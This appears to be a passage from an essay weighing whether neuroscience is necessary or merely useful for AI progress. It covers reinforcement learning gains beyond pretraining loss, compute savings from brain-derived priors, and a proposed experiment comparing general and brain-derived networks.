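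Much of the earlier progress does not appear in the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to later stages of training and to reasoning models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

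Supporters of neuroscience can fairly claim some credit here, since reinforcement learning is a classical idea that AI shares with the study of animals. But it is a decades-old training method, not an architecture. Reasoning models offer a second parallel, because they write out intermediate steps and read them back before answering. Their output returns as input, a little like the feedback loops in a brain. Engineers achieved this with a transformer that has no loops between its layers. Feedback may be as useful in AI as it is in the brain, but engineers may not have needed neuroscience to discover that.

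### When would "unnecessary" and "useful" conflict?

Neuroscience can be unnecessary for reaching an ability and still reduce the compute needed to reach it. Suppose a general network needs 10²⁶ FLOPs to reach some level and a network with a brain-derived prior needs 10²⁴. The general network gets there without the prior, but the prior cuts the compute by 99 per cent. A university limited to 10²⁵ FLOPs would therefore need the prior. The same reasoning applies when the number of examples is limited.

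Many of the best-known supporters argue that drawing on neuroscience could save data, energy or time. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) argue that faster progress in AI requires investment in research that joins it with neuroscience. The paper's 27 signatories include Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to create modern deep learning. In a later essay in The Transmitter, Zador focuses on saving data and energy, and estimates that a live conversation with a model such as ChatGPT takes at least 100 times the power of a whole human brain. Bonner suggests that the right blueprint could speed up learning. The sceptical premises don't contradict any of these claims.

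Ramaswamy goes further and expects biological detail to help networks reason in ways they otherwise couldn't, but warns that too much detail makes a network expensive to run, and wants to find the level at which it is useful. David Sussillo, who has worked on both AI and neuroscience at Google Brain, Meta and Stanford, also signed the 2022 paper. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with Sussillo, concludes that AI will help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term. That is compatible with the sceptic's account of the past few years, and the long-term benefit to AI is still only a hope.

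An experiment could test which side is right. Researchers would train a general network and a brain-derived one on the same data, tune both with equal care, and compare them at increasing amounts of training until at least one reached a human level, both on the task and in the number of examples it needed to learn a new one. If the general network caught up before that level, the brain-derived architecture would not have reduced the training needed to reach it. If the gap lasted, the sceptic would have to accept that the general network permanently needs more training. If the general network levelled off below the target however long it trained, premise 2 would be false for that ability. The vision experiments stop far short of human behaviour, so they can't yet show which of these outcomes is correct.

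A prior could also pass this test without making neuroscience necessary, because engineers might find an equally good structure on their own. Jolicoeur-Martineau improved a supposedly brain-like puzzle solver by removing the part meant to come from the brain. Automated research could make such discoveries more common. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Findings about the brain might still help an automated search by suggesting which designs to try first. Researchers could measure that benefit by comparing how many designs the search has to train before finding a good one, with and without those suggestions.
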